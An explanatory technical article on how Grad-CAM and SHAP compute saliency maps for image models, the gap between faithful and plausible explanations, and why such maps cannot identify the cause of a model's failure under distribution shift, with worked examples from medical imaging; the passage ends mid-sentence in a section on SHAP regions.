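# Grad-CAM and SHAP: how they explain image models, and why they cannot identify the cause of a failure under distribution shift

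## Image models, saliency maps and distribution shift

Grad-CAM and SHAP are methods for explaining the output of a trained machine-learning model. For an image model, each method scores every location in the picture by how much it supposedly mattered to the output, and software usually shows the scores as a coloured overlay. People use these overlays to find out why a model fails, among other purposes. Models often fail under distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. For example, a network that outlines tumours well on one hospital's scans may do it badly on another's. Most of the careful measurements of this problem come from medical imaging, as do most of the examples below.

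### What an image network computes

A convolutional neural network passes an image, stored as a grid of numbers, through a series of layers. In a convolutional layer, a small filter, say three pixels by three, slides across the input. At each position it multiplies the numbers beneath it by its weights and adds the products. The result is a new grid, with high values where the local pattern matches the filter. A layer has many filters, so it produces many grids, one per channel. The grid a channel produces for a particular image is its activation map. Early layers tend to respond to edges and textures, and later layers, whose grids are usually coarser, to larger structures. During training, an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights until the network's outputs agree with labels supplied by people.

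A classifier turns its last activation maps into one score per class, then converts the scores into probabilities. The gradient of any class score with respect to a number inside the network is the rate at which the score would change if that number changed slightly. If the gradient of the "tumour" score with respect to one activation is 0.5, then raising that activation by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.005. Training uses gradients to adjust the network's weights, and Grad-CAM uses them to decide how much each channel counts.

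A classifier assigns one label to a whole image, whereas a segmentation network labels every pixel, so a scan of 256 by 256 pixels gets 65,536 labels. The pixels that the network labels "lesion" form its predicted mask.

Grad-CAM and SHAP each explain a single number, the target score. For a classifier, the obvious choice is the score of the predicted class. A segmentation network has a score for every class at every pixel. Someone has to choose how to reduce these scores to one number, for instance by averaging the lesion score over the predicted mask, and a different choice can give a different map.

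### Where Grad-CAM and SHAP came from

Both methods produce post hoc explanations, meaning that a separate procedure explains the model's output after training without changing the model. For images, the explanation is usually a saliency map, an image-shaped array that rates each location by its supposed importance to the target score. The importance is only supposed because, as *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) puts it, a post hoc explanation is "an output of the explanation method, not of the model".

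Grad-CAM was developed to avoid a restriction of an earlier method, Class Activation Mapping (CAM), which worked only on networks that average their last activation maps and feed the averages straight into the class scores. Anyone with a different network had to rebuild and retrain it. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) reported a comparison in which the rebuilt network's classification error was about three percentage points higher. Grad-CAM takes its channel weights from gradients, so it works on a wide range of convolutional networks without modifying or retraining them. It takes little compute because it needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass.

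Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* to unify existing explanation methods. They showed that six of these methods share one form. Each starts from a base value and adds a contribution for every input feature, so that the total approximates the model's output. They proved that, within this form, only one set of contributions satisfies three conditions they considered desirable. Those contributions are Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide a payoff among players. The general version of SHAP works with any model because it only requires running the model on altered inputs.

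Grad-CAM and SHAP became the usual choices largely because Grad-CAM is convenient and SHAP has a uniqueness proof, but Grad-CAM is the more common of the two for images. *Explainable AI in healthcare*, a review of 36 studies of which only ten concerned imaging, counted about 21 that used SHAP and about 12 that used Grad-CAM. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging* covers 32 studies of volumetric scans, of which 21 used Grad-CAM or a related method and two used SHAP. *Artificial intelligence, explainable deep learning, and generative models for osteoporosis*, a review of bone-disease models, found that SHAP was dominant for tables of patient data, while Grad-CAM and attention maps were dominant for images. It also reports that none of the articles it included had measured whether the explanations were faithful to the model.

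### Faithful maps and plausible maps

A saliency map is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model's output depends on, and plausible to the degree that it looks right to a person, regardless of what the model does. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew this distinction for language models in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, and it largely carries over to images. They warned that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because readers are likely to believe it. They also argued that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who already understood how the model reached its output would not need the explanation. They treated faithfulness as a matter of degree because any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out.

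For a map that is plausible but unfaithful, take Guided Backpropagation, a method that traces gradients back to individual pixels and discards the negative ones on the way. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, applied it to a photograph of a bird and a trained classifier, then replaced the classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroyed everything the network had learned. The map hardly changed, and it still showed a neat bird. The same researchers pointed out that an ordinary edge detector, which involves no trained model whatever, produces strikingly similar pictures. (Grad-CAM's maps did change when the weights did.)

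The opposite case comes from a classifier that did very well on a standard set of photographs. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) computed saliency maps for its "horse" predictions, using a method other than Grad-CAM or SHAP. On some images the map highlighted the lower left corner, which contained no horse, only a small tag naming the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. Although the tag has nothing to do with what makes a horse, the map correctly described what the classifier was using. The researchers confirmed this by editing images. Cutting out the tag weakened the "horse" prediction considerably, and pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". A feature like this tag, which predicts the label in the training data but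 not where the model is later used, is called a spurious cue.

In medical imaging, a map's overlap with the lesion measures plausibility and does not prove that the map is faithful. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained a brain tumour classifier with an extra objective that favoured consistent Grad-CAM maps when the image was flipped or cropped. The share of the map's total score that fell inside the tumour rose from 11% to 18%, but of three tests of faithfulness, one improved, one got worse and one did not change.

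A saliency map's faithfulness also does not depend on how well the model performs. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) point out in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* that faithfulness concerns the learned model, not the task. A poor model can have a faithful map if the map correctly describes what the model's output depended on.

### A lesion segmenter at a second hospital

Suppose one hospital trains a network on MRI scans to outline white matter lesions, the areas of damage that multiple sclerosis leaves in the brain. A second hospital adopts the network and finds that the outlines poorly match those its own radiologists draw. In *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025) start from this situation and name the scanner, the patients and the radiologists as possible causes of the mismatch.

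The definitions come from *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019). Here *Z* is the patient's true anatomy, which nobody observes directly, *X* is the image, and *Y* is the reference mask that a radiologist draws on the image.

Acquisition shift is a change in P(*X*|*Z*), the distribution of images that a given anatomy produces. If the first hospital used a 3-tesla research scanner and the second uses a conventional 1.5-tesla machine, the same brain will look different in their images. Changes in resolution, contrast or scanning protocol are also acquisition shifts.

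Population shift is a change in P(*Z*), the distribution of patients' anatomies. For example, the first hospital's patients may have been mostly older, while the second's are younger and have brains of a different size and appearance. Castro and colleagues regard this as the mildest of the three in principle, because a good model remains valid if its training data covered the kinds of patient it now receives. It may not be valid for kinds that were missing from training.

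Annotation shift is a change in P(*Y*|*X*), the distribution of masks that radiologists would draw on a given image. Radiologists at the second hospital may include the faint rim of a lesion that those at the first hospital left out. As Castro and colleagues note, a segmentation network trained on hand-drawn masks learns to reproduce one group's way of drawing rather than the lesion's true outline. A network trained at the first hospital can therefore score worse at the second even if it still draws masks as it was trained to.

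How much worse depends on the measure. The two common ones compare the predicted mask *A* with the reference mask *B*, and both run from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical masks):

Dice = 2|*A* ∩ *B*| / (|*A*| + |*B*|)

IoU = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

Here |*A*| is the number of pixels in *A*, ∩ denotes the pixels in both masks, and ∪ denotes the pixels in at least one of them. IoU stands for "intersection over union".

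Suppose the network marks 100 pixels as lesion. A radiologist at the first hospital also marks 100, and 90 of them match the network's. Dice is 180/200 = 0.90, and IoU is 90/110, or about 0.82. A radiologist at the second hospital, who draws more generously, marks 150 pixels on the same image, including all 100 of the network's. Dice drops to 200/250 = 0.80 and IoU to 100/150, or about 0.67, only because the reference mask changed.

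IoU is lower than Dice unless the masks match perfectly or do not overlap at all. For a single pair of masks, IoU = Dice / (2 − Dice), so the prediction with the higher Dice also has the higher IoU. The formula does not convert an average Dice over many scans into an average IoU, because the relation is not linear.

### Three questions about a failure

Someone at the second hospital who opens a saliency map for a bad mask may want to know any of these things:

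- Which pixels did the output depend on?
- Is the output wrong?
- Why is it wrong?

A saliency map can help answer only the question of what the model's prediction depends on, and only to the extent that the map is faithful to the model. The questions are easy to confuse, partly because a map that highlights something odd seems to answer all of them.

Checking whether an output is wrong requires a reference to compare it with. In the hospital's daily work there is usually no reference, because new scans arrive without hand-drawn masks. Failure detection, which means deciding without labels whether an output is probably wrong, is therefore a research problem of its own. A sensible-looking map is not enough to show that the output is correct. Selvaraju and colleagues made tiny alterations to a photograph of a dog and a cat so that a classifier labeled it an airliner with more than 99.99% confidence.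 When they used Grad-CAM to produce "dog" and "cat" maps of the altered picture, the maps still highlighted the dog and the cat. The researchers took this as a sign that Grad-CAM is robust, but it also shows that well-placed maps can accompany a completely wrong output.

Failure diagnosis means finding out why a model's output is wrong. Knowing that the data have shifted is not enough to choose a remedy, because different shifts need different remedies. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) discuss this for classifiers in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*. If a disease has simply become more common among the patients, a light adjustment of the model's output probabilities can often fix the problem. If the images have changed instead, the same adjustment may do serious damage. These shifts can be hard to tell apart, because a new scanner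 may alter the spread of a model's outputs in much the same way as a change in how many patients are ill.

"Why" needs a definition before anyone can test an answer to it. Here the cause of a failure means a difference between the two settings whose removal would restore performance. Gordaliza and colleagues write the loss of performance as

Δ*M* = *M*(training setting) − *M*(new setting)

where *M* is a measure such as the average Dice score, and they ask how much of Δ*M* each difference between the settings accounts for. In the example, the scanner is a cause if scanning the second hospital's patients on the first hospital's machine would bring the Dice score back up. The way of drawing is a cause if the score would recover once the first hospital's radiologists redrew the reference masks. Both can hold in part. The effect of one difference can also depend on another, as when the weaker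 scanner does little harm to images of large lesions and a lot to images of small ones, and the second hospital's patients happen to have small ones.

On this definition, the network's weights are not the cause of the failure, because the network worked with the same weights at the first hospital. The second hospital needs to find out what changed. A different network might still have coped, and retraining on the second hospital's scans may well be the easiest repair.

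## How Grad-CAM computes a map, and where the calculation loses information

Grad-CAM combines all the activation maps of one convolutional layer, often several hundred, into a single heatmap. It gives each channel one weight for the whole image, which keeps the method simple but means it can highlight places that do not affect the network's output.

### The calculation, step by step

The user first chooses a target score, written *y* here. For a classifier, Selvaraju and colleagues use the score of one class before the softmax, the function that converts all the class scores into probabilities. A class's probability can rise because another class's score fell, but its raw score does not depend on the other scores, so a map of that raw score leaves out the comparison between classes. The region that raises the score for "malignant" may raise the score for "benign" just as much. *Class Activation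 Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 papers, describes a variant, Finer-CAM, that explains why one class scores higher than a similar one.

The user also chooses a convolutional layer. This is usually the last one, because its channels tend to respond to the largest structures and its activations still have positions in a grid. In some networks, dense layers follow, and these lose the positions because every output depends on every input.

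The software then runs the image through the network and works backwards from *y* to the chosen layer. Let *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*) be the activation of channel *k* at row *i* and column *j*, in a grid of height *H* and width *W*. The backward pass computes a separate gradient, ∂*y*/∂*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*), for each activation.

A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in an activation, which can differ greatly from the activation's total contribution. Suppose *y* rises with an activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays level. At an activation of 5, the gradient is zero, yet setting the activation to zero would lower *y*. Eshghi and colleagues list this problem, known as saturation, among the recurring weaknesses of gradient-based maps.

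Grad-CAM next averages each channel's gradients over all locations to get the channel's weight:

αₖ = (1/*HW*) Σᵢⱼ ∂*y*/∂*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

This averaging step discards information about where in the image the channel mattered. If a channel raises the score in one corner and lowers it in another, the two effects may average to a weight near zero.

Grad-CAM then multiplies each activation map by its weight, adds up the results and sets negative values to zero:

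*L*(*i*, *j*) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*))

The sum does not show which channels contributed at a location, or whether large positive and negative contributions cancelled out there. Setting negative values to zero removes the evidence against the class, so on the finished map a location that lowered the score looks the same as one that had no effect.

Selvaraju and colleagues tested this clipping by using the maps to draw boxes around objects in photographs. The error rate was 59.7% with clipping and 75.0% without it. Clipped maps were better at locating objects, but that makes them plausible, with little bearing on whether they are faithful. In the same series of tests, the researchers replaced every gradient with its absolute value. This erases the difference between raising the score and lowering it, yet the error rate fell slightly further, to 58.2%.

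Finally, the software enlarges the small grid to the size of the image, interpolating between the grid points. It usually rescales the map so that its highest value is 1. A map of weak evidence can then look as bright as a map of strong evidence, so the colours on two overlays do not show which image had more evidence for the class.

### When averaging loses nothing

Many classifiers have the structure that CAM requires: global average pooling of the last activation maps, then a linear layer. ResNets, DenseNets and GoogLeNet, three widely used designs, are built this way. The linear layer multiplies the channel averages by the weights *w*ₖ for the class and adds a constant *b*, the bias:

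*y* = *b* + Σₖ *w*ₖ · (1/*HW*) Σᵢⱼ *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

Here every activation in channel *k* has the same gradient, *w*ₖ/*HW*. Averaging identical numbers changes nothing, so for these networks the averaging step loses no information, provided that the user has chosen the last convolutional layer. Apart from the constant factor 1/*HW*, which disappears in the rescaling, Grad-CAM gives the positive part of

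*C*(*i*, *j*) = Σₖ *w*ₖ*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

This is the class activation map that the older method, CAM, produces. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) compared the two calculations on eight chest radiographs in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* The results differed by at most 0.000016, on maps whose values peaked at 31.25.

Adding up *C* over all locations and comparing the result with the formula for *y* gives

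Σᵢⱼ *C*(*i*, *j*) = *HW*(*y* − *b*)

The class activation map therefore spreads the score, minus its bias, over the image. Chapagai and colleagues call the map a spatial rearrangement of the evidence that the score already summarizes, and conclude that it is not an independent measurement of the decision.

For example, if the grid is 2 by 2 and the score exceeds the bias by 3, the map must add up to 12. One location may hold all 12, each of the four may hold 3, or one may hold 20, another −8 and the other two 0. The map shows which of these is the case, which can't be worked out from the score alone. But if the network gives a score well above the bias to a disease that the patient does not have, the map must still have a large positive total, and some part of the image will appear to support the wrong diagnosis. Finding such a region is therefore no reason to trust the diagnosis more.

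The equation holds only for the unclipped map. If one location has a value of 20 and another has −8, Grad-CAM keeps the 20 and replaces the −8 with zero, so the values it displays no longer add up to the score.

### When a channel's effect depends on location

Other networks do not pool each channel to a single value before the final layers. VGG-16, an older design still used in many experiments, passes the individual activations to dense layers, which can weight the same channel differently at each location. The channel's gradients can then differ across locations, even in sign.

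For example, a network could have two channels, A and B, each with a 2 by 2 grid of activations. These activations feed directly into one linear layer with zero bias, so the gradients are that layer's weights.

| Location | A: activation | A: gradient | B: activation | B: gradient | Grad-CAM | Sum of activation × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +4 |
| Top right | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
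| Bottom left | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 1 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 1 | −4 |

Channel A's gradients average −0.5 and channel B's average +0.5. At the top left, the weighted sum is −0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = −2, which Grad-CAM sets to 0. At the bottom right, it is −0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 1. The map therefore highlights only the bottom right.

The last column shows how much each location adds to the score. Setting the activation at the top left to zero would lower the score by 4, and setting those at the bottom right to zero would raise it by 4. Grad-CAM has highlighted the bottom right, which counts against the class, and left out the top left, which counts for it. The error in channel A comes from the top right and bottom left, where the gradient is −1 but the activation is zero. These locations add nothing to the score, but their gradients are half of those averaged to set A's weight.

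Draelos and Carin (2020) identified this problem in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*. Their alternative, HiResCAM, skips the averaging and multiplies each activation by its own gradient:

*R*(*i*, *j*) = Σₖ *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*) · ∂*y*/∂*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

In the example, this gives the last column of the table. After the usual clipping, only the top left remains.

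Draelos and Carin proved that HiResCAM is faithful when the network has a single fully connected (dense) layer after its convolutions and the user applies the method to the last convolutional layer. In such a network, the score is the bias plus the sum of every activation times its weight, and the gradients are the weights. The values in the HiResCAM map are therefore the terms of that sum, grouped by location. The guarantee also covers networks with global average pooling, for which CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM all give the same map up to scale. It does not cover networks with several dense layers or maps from earlier convolutional layers. *Leveraging CAM Algorithms for Explaining Medical Semantic Segmentation* (Rheude, Wirtz and colleagues, 2024) applies the HiResCAM formula to segmentation networks, which also lack the final pooling step.

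To measure the difference, Draelos and Carin trained a ResNet and a DenseNet to classify everyday photographs. They modified both networks to end in one fully connected layer without pooling, so that the guarantee held and the two methods could disagree. They then computed the distance between each map and the true contributions of the locations. HiResCAM's distance was zero, as the proof guarantees. Grad-CAM's average distance for the 20 kinds of object ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes, both in the ResNet.

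However, when Draelos and Carin showed paid online workers 250 pairs of Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps from the ResNet, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object. This held for most kinds of object. Grad-CAM also did slightly better when the researchers turned the maps into masks and compared them with the objects' outlines. Its average IoU was 0.318 against 0.291 for HiResCAM in the ResNet, and 0.294 against 0.289 in the DenseNet. The researchers suggest that averaging spreads the map beyond the locations the network used, and that the extra area often happens to cover more of the object. This can make the map more plausible even though it is less faithful to the network.

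The extra area can also fall in the wrong place. Draelos and Carin show two chest CT scans for which a network predicted a lung abnormality. HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, while Grad-CAM highlighted the body wall and the heart. A radiologist who saw only the Grad-CAM maps might conclude that the network had learned something irrelevant. Because Draelos and Carin chose these two scans as examples, we cannot tell from them how often this happens.

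### Other ways to weight the channels

Several later methods keep the weighted sum of activation maps but compute the weights differently. Grad-CAM++ uses higher-order derivatives as well as the gradient. According to *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026), this improves localization but leaves the method sensitive to noise in the gradients. Smooth Grad-CAM++ reduces the noise by averaging the maps of many slightly altered copies of the image, but the averaging can blur fine detail.

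Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM weight the channels without using gradients. Score-CAM enlarges each activation map, uses it to mask the image, runs the network on the masked image and bases the channel's weight on the resulting score. Ablation-CAM sets one channel to zero at a time and records how much the score falls. Both methods avoid the saturation problem described above because they measure the effect of a large change, but they need many runs of the network for each explanation.

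Before averaging, XGrad-CAM multiplies the gradient at each location by that location's share of the channel's total activation. Gradients at locations with zero activation then no longer affect the weight. In the 2 by 2 example, the weights become 0.15 for channel A and −0.25 for channel B. The map before clipping is 0.6 at the top left and −0.6 at the bottom right, so the signs are now correct.

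All of these methods still use one weight for a whole channel. If the later layers use a channel's activations in the upper half of the image but not in the lower half, the same weight applies to both halves.

### A network that cannot use part of the image

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) built such a network for *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*. They removed the last pooling step from VGG-16, so that the final convolutional layer produced 256 activation maps of 14 by 14. In the first dense layer, they permanently set every weight attached to the bottom nine of the 14 rows to zero, so nothing in those rows could affect the output.

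Activations in the upper rows also depend on pixels some way below them, so part of the bottom nine-fourteenths of the image can still affect the output. The researchers traced these connections back to the image and found that the output could not depend on the lowest 54 of the 224 rows of pixels, or 24% of the image, which they call the dead zone. The network still worked reasonably well after training on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. It put the right class first for 66.5% of test images, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the zeroed weights.

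The researchers then made two sets of 100 test images with an animal in the dead zone and another of the same kind above it. For STACK-MIX, they joined the upper part of one ImageNet photograph to the lower part of another. For STACK-GEN, they used an image generator to produce pictures of one animal on top of another. They measured each map by

μ = ‖map inside the dead zone‖ / ‖whole map‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared values. A faithful map would score 0. The table gives 100μ, averaged over the images, with the standard deviation.

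| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 ± 13.4 | 21.6 ± 11.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 ± 8.1 | 28.5 ± 7.9 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 ± 9.0 | 22.8 ± 9.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 ± 10.3 | 18.5 ± 10.6 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 ± 9.9 | 20.8 ± 9.6 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

Because μ is a ratio of square roots, a score of 22.7 does not mean that 22.7% of the highlighting fell in the dead zone. A map with the same value everywhere would score about 49, although the dead zone is only 24% of the image. Grad-CAM therefore put less weight on the dead zone than a uniform map would, but it should have put none there. XGrad-CAM did no better, even though it corrects the 2 by 2 example. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM, which don't use gradients, did little better, if at all.

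Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved a result about a simpler network with one convolutional layer, a pooling step and one linear layer. They set the linear layer's weights for the lower half of the grid to zero and drew all the other weights at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. If the convolutional layer has *V* filters and *V* is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM value at any location satisfies

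E[*L*(*i*, *j*)] ≥ ((*V* − 20)/√*V*) · √(*h*′*w*′/16π) · (τ²/*hw*) · ‖*m*‖

Here *h* × *w* is the size of the grid before pooling, *h*′ × *w*′ is its size after pooling, and *m* is the patch of the image beneath the location. The right-hand side is positive wherever the patch is not completely black, including in the half that cannot affect the output.

Much of this result comes from the clipping step. The random weights are symmetric around zero, so the sum before clipping is as likely to be negative as positive at any location. Clipping sets negative sums to zero, which makes the average positive. The theorem covers only untrained networks. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)*, a short version presented at the IJCAI conference in 2025, names this as the theorem's main limitation. The experiment on the trained network is therefore stronger evidence that the problem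 matters in practice.

That experiment shows that the error can happen, but not how common it is. The researchers deliberately cut off part of the image and always placed an animal there to activate the channels. Ordinary networks rarely ignore a whole band of the image so completely, but if one did, the user could not tell from its Grad-CAM map. Randomizing a network's weights changes its Grad-CAM maps, but a method can pass that test and still make this error.

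The network has three dense layers, so HiResCAM's guarantee does not apply to it. HiResCAM scores zero here because the gradients in the bottom nine rows are exactly zero. Those zero gradients also leave its enlarged map blank over the lowest 136 rows of pixels, or 61% of the image. The dead zone covers only 24% of the image, so HiResCAM never highlights another 37% that can influence the output.

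### Resolution and the choice of layer

The blank area in the HiResCAM maps comes from the final enlargement, which affects Grad-CAM just as much. When software stretches a 14 by 14 grid over a 224 by 224 pixel image, each grid location covers a 16 by 16 pixel square, but the activation there depends on a much larger part of the image. In the masked network, the lowest usable grid row covers pixel rows 65 to 80 after enlargement, yet its activations depend on pixels as far down as row 170. HiResCAM's guarantee applies to grid locations and does not identify the pixels that produced the activations there.

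The grid also limits the detail a map can show. The DenseNet that Chapagai and colleagues used on chest radiographs reduces an image of 320 by 320 pixels to a grid of 10 by 10, so each location covers 32 by 32 pixels. The map cannot trace the outline of a nodule smaller than that. When Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps to help train a segmentation network, the network missed some very thin bicycles. They suggest that this may be because the maps have low resolution. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* attributes a similar weakness, the loss of small or low-contrast features, to the averaging of gradients. The two explanations are compatible, since a small feature occupies few grid locations and so has little influence on the channel's average.

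An earlier layer has a finer grid, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that localization got steadily worse as they moved to earlier layers of VGG-16 and AlexNet. Channels there respond to local features such as edges, which occur in objects of every class. Even in a network with global average pooling, the gradients at an earlier layer generally vary by location, so averaging them loses information and Grad-CAM no longer equals the class activation map. LayerCAM, a variant designed partly for this situation, weights each location by its own gradient, keeping only positive gradients, and can therefore collect finer detail from earlier layers.

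There is no general rule for choosing the layer. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* warns that Grad-CAM needs a carefully selected layer to find clinically relevant regions. But choosing the layer whose map best matches those regions would favour maps that look plausible, and could hide a network's reliance on something else. A user who wants to know what the network relies on should choose the layer before looking at the maps.

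Selvaraju and colleagues offered another way to add detail, Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the enlarged Grad-CAM map by the output of Guided Backpropagation. The combined map is sharp enough to show a cat's stripes, but that detail comes from Guided Backpropagation, whose output barely depends on the network's weights, as the bird example showed. So the sharper map does not show more precisely what the network used.

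### Grad-CAM on transformers

Grad-CAM needs convolutional activation maps, which a vision transformer does not have. The transformer cuts the image into square patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers called a token. A series of blocks then updates each token with information from all the others, through an operation called attention. Many vision transformers add a class token, which belongs to no patch, and compute the class scores from that token alone.

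To apply Grad-CAM, users treat the patches as locations and the positions in each token's list as channels. Chapagai and colleagues did this with ViT-B/16, a common vision transformer, which divided their radiographs into 20 by 20 patches and described each patch with 768 numbers. Their formula is

αₖ = Σᵤ ∂*y*/∂*A*ᵤₖ  and  *L*(*u*) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ*A*ᵤₖ)

where *A*ᵤₖ is the *k*th number in the token for patch *u*. They add up the gradients where the original formula averages them, which makes no difference after rescaling.

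The map is computed from the tokens just before the attention step of the last block. Tokens from any later point would not work, because after that step the patch tokens can no longer affect the class token, so their gradients are all zero. But the class token has already taken in information from the patches in every earlier block. The map leaves this out and covers only what the patches contribute in the last attention step.

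The positions on the map are also less certain than in a convolutional network. As Eshghi and colleagues point out, convolution works locally by design, whereas attention connects distant parts of the image. After several blocks, the token for a corner patch may mainly carry information from the centre, but Grad-CAM would still highlight the corner.

Chapagai and colleagues compared the maps of their two networks on 520 findings that radiologists had outlined. The highest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the outline for 57.5% of the findings with the DenseNet and 38.1% with the transformer, even though the transformer's grid was twice as fine in each direction. The transformer may have relied more on areas outside the outlines, which could explain part of the gap. The researchers still considered Grad-CAM a weak explainer for the transformer and used SHAP and one other method as their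 reference for it.

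## How SHAP divides credit among image regions, and what the division depends on

Grad-CAM computes its map from gradients and activations inside the network, whereas SHAP, in its general form, needs only the network's outputs. It replaces parts of the image, runs the network again, records how the target score changes, and divides the score among the parts by a rule from game theory. The rule fixes the division once someone has chosen the parts and what replaces them, and both choices can change the map.

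### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed the rule in 1953 for players who earn something together and have to share it. Let *N* be the set of all *n* players, and let *v*(*S*) be what a group *S* would earn without the others. The Shapley value of player *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] · [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

where the sum runs over every group *S* that does not include *i*. The second bracket is the amount that player *i* adds by joining *S*. The first is the probability that exactly the members of *S* arrive before *i* if all the players arrive in random order. A player's Shapley value is therefore the average amount that the player adds on arrival, over all possible orders.

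It is the only way of sharing that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to *v*(*N*) − *v*(∅), the difference between what everyone earns together and what an empty group earns.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group get the same share.
- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- Linearity: if the payoff is the sum of two payoffs, each player's share is the sum of that player's shares in the two.

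Lundberg and Lee justified SHAP with a slightly different list of conditions. Their "local accuracy" corresponds to efficiency, and their "missingness" gives no credit to a feature missing from the input. "Consistency" requires that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every group, the feature's credit does not fall. They claimed that these conditions made symmetry redundant.

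Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, showed that Lundberg and Lee's three conditions do not single out the Shapley value. Their counterexample is a model that multiplies three inputs, each of which is 1 in the case to be explained and nearly always 0 elsewhere. If we always add the inputs in the same order and credit each with the change it produces, almost all the credit goes to the last one. This procedure satisfies all three conditions, yet the Shapley value gives each input about a third. Requiring symmetry as well is an easy way to restore uniqueness, but they also had a more serious objection, which concerns the choice of *v*.

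### What replaces an absent region

For an image, the players are regions and the payoff is the target score. A network requires a complete image, so SHAP cannot simply leave a region out. It requires a value function that defines the model's output when only the regions in *S* are "present". The usual one keeps the regions in *S*, fills the rest with pixels from a set of background images, and averages the resulting scores. The background can also be a single fill, such as uniform grey. By the efficiency axiom, the credits add up to the difference between the image's score and the average score of the background.

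For example, suppose a model outputs 0.8 when its input contains a lesion *L* or a scanner mark *T*, and 0 otherwise. The image being explained has both. The table gives the value function and the resulting credit for two backgrounds.

| | Background with neither lesion nor mark | Background images that all carry the mark |
|---|---|---|
| *v*(nothing present) | 0 | 0.8 |
| *v*(*L* present) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
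| *v*(*T* present) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| *v*(both present) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Credit for *L* | 0.4 | 0 |
| Credit for *T* | 0.4 | 0 |

In the first column, whichever region is added first raises the output by 0.8, and the other adds nothing. Each region is added first in half of the orders, so each gets a credit of 0.4. Yet removing either one alone from the image would leave the output at 0.8, so a region's credit is not the amount by which the output would fall without it.

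In the second column, removing the mark only replaces it with another mark. The output is 0.8 whichever regions are present, so SHAP has no difference in output to divide among them.

Both columns are correct for the same model and image. The first compares the image with healthy, unmarked scans, and the second with scans on which the model already outputs 0.8. Suppose the second hospital's scanner prints the mark on every scan, and the user takes the background from those scans. The map then gives the mark no credit, although the mark alone would make the model report a lesion in every patient. With a background from the first hospital, where scans have no mark, the mark would get half the credit.

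A fixed fill colour causes a similar problem. A region that already has the fill colour does not change when SHAP "removes" it, so it always gets zero credit. With a black fill, the completely black areas of a scan never get credit, even if the network relies on their being black.

Sundararajan and Najmi consider the freedom to choose a background useful if the user chooses thoughtfully. Their example is a rejected loan application. If the background applicant is the same age as the real one, the explanation gives age no credit and concentrates on things the applicant can change. But the explanation makes sense only to a reader who knows which background it used. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* likewise warns that SHAP's faithfulness depends on how the user defines the features and samples the background.

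### From pixels to regions

The Shapley formula involves every possible group of players, and *n* players form 2ⁿ groups. Fifty players form more than 10¹⁵. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, so computing exact values for single pixels is infeasible. Software therefore groups pixels into regions.

Another reason is that, in practice, a region's credit may be spread over thousands of pixels, each with a share too small to estimate well. Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, argue instead that the dummy axiom would wrongly give every pixel zero when a network needs a region as a whole but no single pixel in it makes any difference. But the axiom applies only to a pixel that adds nothing to any group, including groups without its neighbours. If that were true of every pixel in the region, adding them one by one would never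 change the score, and the region as a whole would not matter either.

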